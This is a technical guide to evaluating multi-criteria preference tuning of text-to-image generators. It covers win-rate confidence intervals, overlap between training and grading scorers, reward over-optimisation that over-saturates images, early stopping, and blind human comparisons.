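Separate win rates also don't show whether the same images win on every criterion. Ba and colleagues propose reporting the joint domination rate, which is the share of prompts on which the tuned image beats the untuned one on every score, and the joint collapse rate, which is the share on which it loses on every score. With four unrelated scores and no real change from tuning, each rate would be about 6%. Even with their own method, PG-OT, the tuned image wins on all four scores for only 17.1% of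 prompts, and it loses on all four for 2.4%.

The paper's main claim about joint domination is less secure. The paper reports that PG-OT beats the untuned generator on both ICT and HP for 48.0% of prompts, compared with 36.2% for the generator in the table. But the generator in the table wins 52.5% of prompts on ICT and 90.3% on HP, so it must win on both for at least 42.7%, unless the win rates count ties that the joint rate leaves out. The improvement would then be at most about 5 points instead of 12.

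### Put an interval on every win rate

For a win rate p on n independent prompts, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 - p)/n)

MCDPO, which gives the generator a list of wins and losses, had a win rate of 57.6% on CLIP. With 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 62%. The tuned generator probably matches prompts better by this measure, but the improvement could be anywhere from slight to moderate.

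The number of prompts matters more than the number of images. The 57.6% comes from Pick-a-Pic's prompts, and most of the win rates that *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* reports on those prompts are multiples of 0.04 points. This is consistent with 2,500 comparisons, perhaps from five images for each of 500 prompts. If all 2,500 were independent, the interval would shrink to between 55.7% and 59.6%. But a generator that draws a green door when the prompt asks for a blue one will probably repeat the mistake in other images for that prompt, so the right interval lies between this one and the earlier, wider one. A developer can estimate it by resampling whole prompts, with all their images, and recalculating the win rate each time.

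Comparing two methods takes more data than comparing one with the untuned generator. Ordinary DPO on conflict-free pairs won 62.8% on CLIP, 5.2 points more than MCDPO. If the two results are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points with an effective sample of 500 prompts and 2.7 points with 2,500. Filtering therefore probably improves fidelity more than MCDPO does, but this is not certain. Comparing the two methods' images directly, prompt by prompt, would usually show which is better with fewer prompts.

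An interval applies only to the kind of prompts tested. On Parti-Prompts, MCDPO's win rate on CLIP was 50.7%, with an interval from 48% to 53%, so there is no evidence that fidelity improved on those prompts. Its average win rate over six scorers on the same prompts was 76.6%. The interval also doesn't account for variation between training runs, which a developer can only measure by training again with another random seed.

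### When the training scorers also grade the images

Many papers use the same scorers to label the training pairs and to grade the results, which overstates the improvement. Suppose each score is the sum of an image's true quality and an unrelated error that varies just as much. If a developer picks the best-scoring of 16 images, the score rises by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of true quality, but half of that gain is error. If the errors are systematic, a generator trained on the chosen images learns the features the scorer overrates, such as bright colours, and the same scorer then counts them as improvements.

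The table lists the checks in each method's main comparison:

| Method | Used in training | Other automated checks | Human judgement | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BalancedDPO | HPS, CLIP, PickScore, aesthetic predictor | None | None | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL |
| CaPO | MPS, VQAscore, VILA | GenEval | None | SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium |
| VisionReward with dominance | VisionReward | PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, aesthetic predictor | None | SDXL |
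| MCDPO | Human choices, PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, aesthetic predictor | ImageReward, MPS | Ranking on 100 prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL |
| CPO | An agent's attribute labels | PickScore, HPSv2 | Seven criteria, compared separately | SDXL, FLUX |
| PG-OT | ICT, HP, CLIP, HPS | PickScore, ImageReward, aesthetic predictor | One figure for fidelity and appeal | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo |
| Ban and colleagues' three rewards | Arena preference score, two checklists | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 | Overall votes on Arena | FLUX.2 dev |

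BalancedDPO has the largest overlap, because Tamboli and colleagues used the same four scorers to label the training data and to grade the results. MCDPO's results give a rough estimate of how much such overlap matters. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its win rates average 82% on the four scorers that supplied labels and 80% on the two that did not. On SDXL, both averages are about 71%. Most of MCDPO's improvement therefore also appears on scorers that were not used to train it.

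A scorer that wasn't used in training can still make the same errors as those that were. MPS, PickScore and HPSv2 all start from CLIP, so MPS is a weaker check on MCDPO than ImageReward, which starts from BLIP. Sharing training data matters too, but it does not make two scorers interchangeable. *DiT-Reward* (2026) describes a scorer that uses the same data mixture as HPSv3 but starts from a diffusion model instead of a vision-language model. In a matched reinforcement-learning test, the generator trained on DiT-Reward scored higher overall than the one trained on HPSv3 at every checkpoint, under two separate judges. The paper suggests that the diffusion model is better at structure and that HPSv3 keeps an advantage in following the text, a difference that the overall score alone does not show.

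Compositional tests such as GenEval are more independent because they check facts about the picture, such as whether it contains three bicycles, but they are a poor measure of beauty. They stop being independent once a developer trains on them. Flow-GRPO, for example, combined GenEval with PickScore as rewards.

### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, happens when training keeps raising a score even though the pictures have stopped improving or are getting worse. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, using Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. They trained versions with one billion and seven billion parameters for about 3,000 steps on each of several rewards, including HPS for human preference and Grounding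 DINO, an object detector, for fidelity.

GPT-4o then judged the images on WISE, a set of prompts that require some knowledge of the world. One asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, so the picture should show mooncakes. Higher is better in every column:

| Generator | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, untuned | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1B, trained on HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
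| 7B, untuned | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B, trained on HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7B, trained on the detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| 7B, trained on both | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

Training the larger generator on HPS made its images more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful. The unweighted average of the three scores still rose, from 0.511 to 0.515. The smaller generator improved on all three criteria with the same reward, probably because it had more obvious faults to correct. On the larger generator, using both rewards worked better than using either alone, although Hong and colleagues still saw unrealistic, over-saturated pictures.

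Each reward left recognisable faults. Training with HPS produced vivid backgrounds and too much colour. Training with the detector, or with a model that judges whether an image matches its prompt, produced simple scenes centred on one object. Bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs remained with all the rewards, and one image showed a human body merged with a bear's head.

To see why training did not remove these faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, one with a visible fault and one without. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, which is no better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor did so in 42%, so it tended to favour the faulty image. ImageReward did best of the existing scorers, with 68%. The researchers then wrote a question about faults for a vision-language model and refined it automatically on about 200 labelled images.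 The resulting score was higher for the clean image in 80% of pairs. Adding this score to HPS raised the larger generator's realism from 0.475 to 0.661 and lowered its aesthetics from 0.653 to 0.582, which was still higher than before tuning.

GPT-4o's ratings are only a substitute for people's judgement, but other experiments show similar damage. In *Pref-GRPO*, training on HPSv2 kept raising the HPSv2 score, but the pictures were severely over-saturated from about step 160. In a 2025 paper on reward models, Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP until it failed. The average beauty score fell from 6.29 to 5.18, and the pictures' compressed file size fell by 11%, a sign that they contained less detail.

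Lost variety is harder to detect, because comparing one image per prompt cannot reveal it. If every bicycle comes out in the same pose and light, each picture can still win its comparison. Hong and colleagues report less variety after training on the detector or the matching model, but they judged this by eye. A developer can measure it by generating, say, 16 images per prompt, using an image network to calculate how similar they are, and comparing the result with the untuned generator's.

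### Choose when to stop

Early stopping works if the developer tracks a score that training does not use. Ba and colleagues recorded four scores while they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP alone. The figures are changes from the untuned generator:

| Step | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | -0.08% | -0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | -2.58% | -1.00% |
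| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | -2.78% | -4.38% |

A developer who watched only CLIP would continue to step 400. By then, HP had fallen by about 0.034, about 15 times the increase that produced the 90% win rate in the earlier experiment. A developer who also watched HPS or HP would stop near step 200, with almost half of the CLIP gain and practically no loss. Watching ICT would not have revealed the problem, because ICT, like CLIP, measures fidelity to the prompt. The scores held out of training therefore need to cover every criterion.

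Another option is to inspect images during training. Ba and colleagues had GPT-4o check samples at fixed intervals for early signs of collapse. Its judgments matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples, and the inspections used about 0.4% of the training budget. When it found a problem, they removed the reward responsible and went back to an earlier checkpoint.

Stopping early can favour some criteria over others. *Z-Reward* (2026) tracks four criteria during training and finds that realism and aesthetics improve faster than fidelity to the prompt and physical plausibility. A developer who stops as soon as the pictures look good may therefore stop before the model follows details of the prompt, such as a request for a blue door. The developer should also choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report results on another, since the best of several checkpoints scores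 highest partly by luck.

### Ask people about one criterion at a time

In a blind comparison, people see images from the tuned and untuned generators side by side in random order, without knowing which generator made which. Separate groups should judge fidelity and beauty, to limit the halo effect. A concrete question such as "Is the door blue?" also helps, because an image's beauty has little bearing on the answer.

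Few papers check each criterion after training. *Z-Reward* follows its four curves with a blind human test on the same prompts. People preferred the tuned generator, which is good evidence that the pictures improved overall, but the test gives only one net preference, not a result for each criterion. Ba and colleagues asked ten annotators to consider both fidelity and appeal on 300 prompts, then reported a single win rate against each rival. PG-OT won 76.3% of comparisons with the untuned generator and 61.3% with the one trained on HP. All seven published percentages correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 93, which suggests about 93 comparisons per rival instead of 300. If so, the confidence interval for the 61.3% is 51% to 71%.

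*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for correct lettering and has people compare the results separately on text accuracy and visual quality. Its method, ThermoDPO, generally wins on visual quality and is competitive with other methods on text accuracy. But the test has only 30 prompts, and with one vote per prompt, a result near 50% has a margin of error of 18 percentage points. A developer needs about 200 independent comparisons per criterion to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%.

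A real improvement may produce only a modest win rate, because people disagree. In the TASTE study, one designer agreed with the other four on only about 60% of pairs. A few pairs in which both images come from the untuned generator help check the procedure, since neither side should win more than about half of them.

### Results from newer generators

Much of the evidence for methods with several criteria comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and SDXL (2023), and may not carry over to newer generators. Ba and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that older scorers can improve Stable Diffusion 1.5, which often misses parts of the prompt, but push newer generators toward sparse, less attractive pictures. Results from Janus-Pro fit this argument, since only the larger of its two sizes lost realism when trained on HPS. MCDPO's average win rate also falls from 81% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to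 71% on SDXL, though it used far fewer training pairs on SDXL.

Few tests so far have used generators released since 2025. Janus-Pro is one such generator, and the most recent is FLUX.2 dev, which Ban and colleagues tuned on three rewards. The tuned version gained 57 Elo points on Arena, which corresponds to people choosing it over the untuned version about 58% of the time, less than the automated judge's 64%. Arena's users voted only on which image was better overall, so it is unclear from their votes whether fidelity, beauty or both improved.
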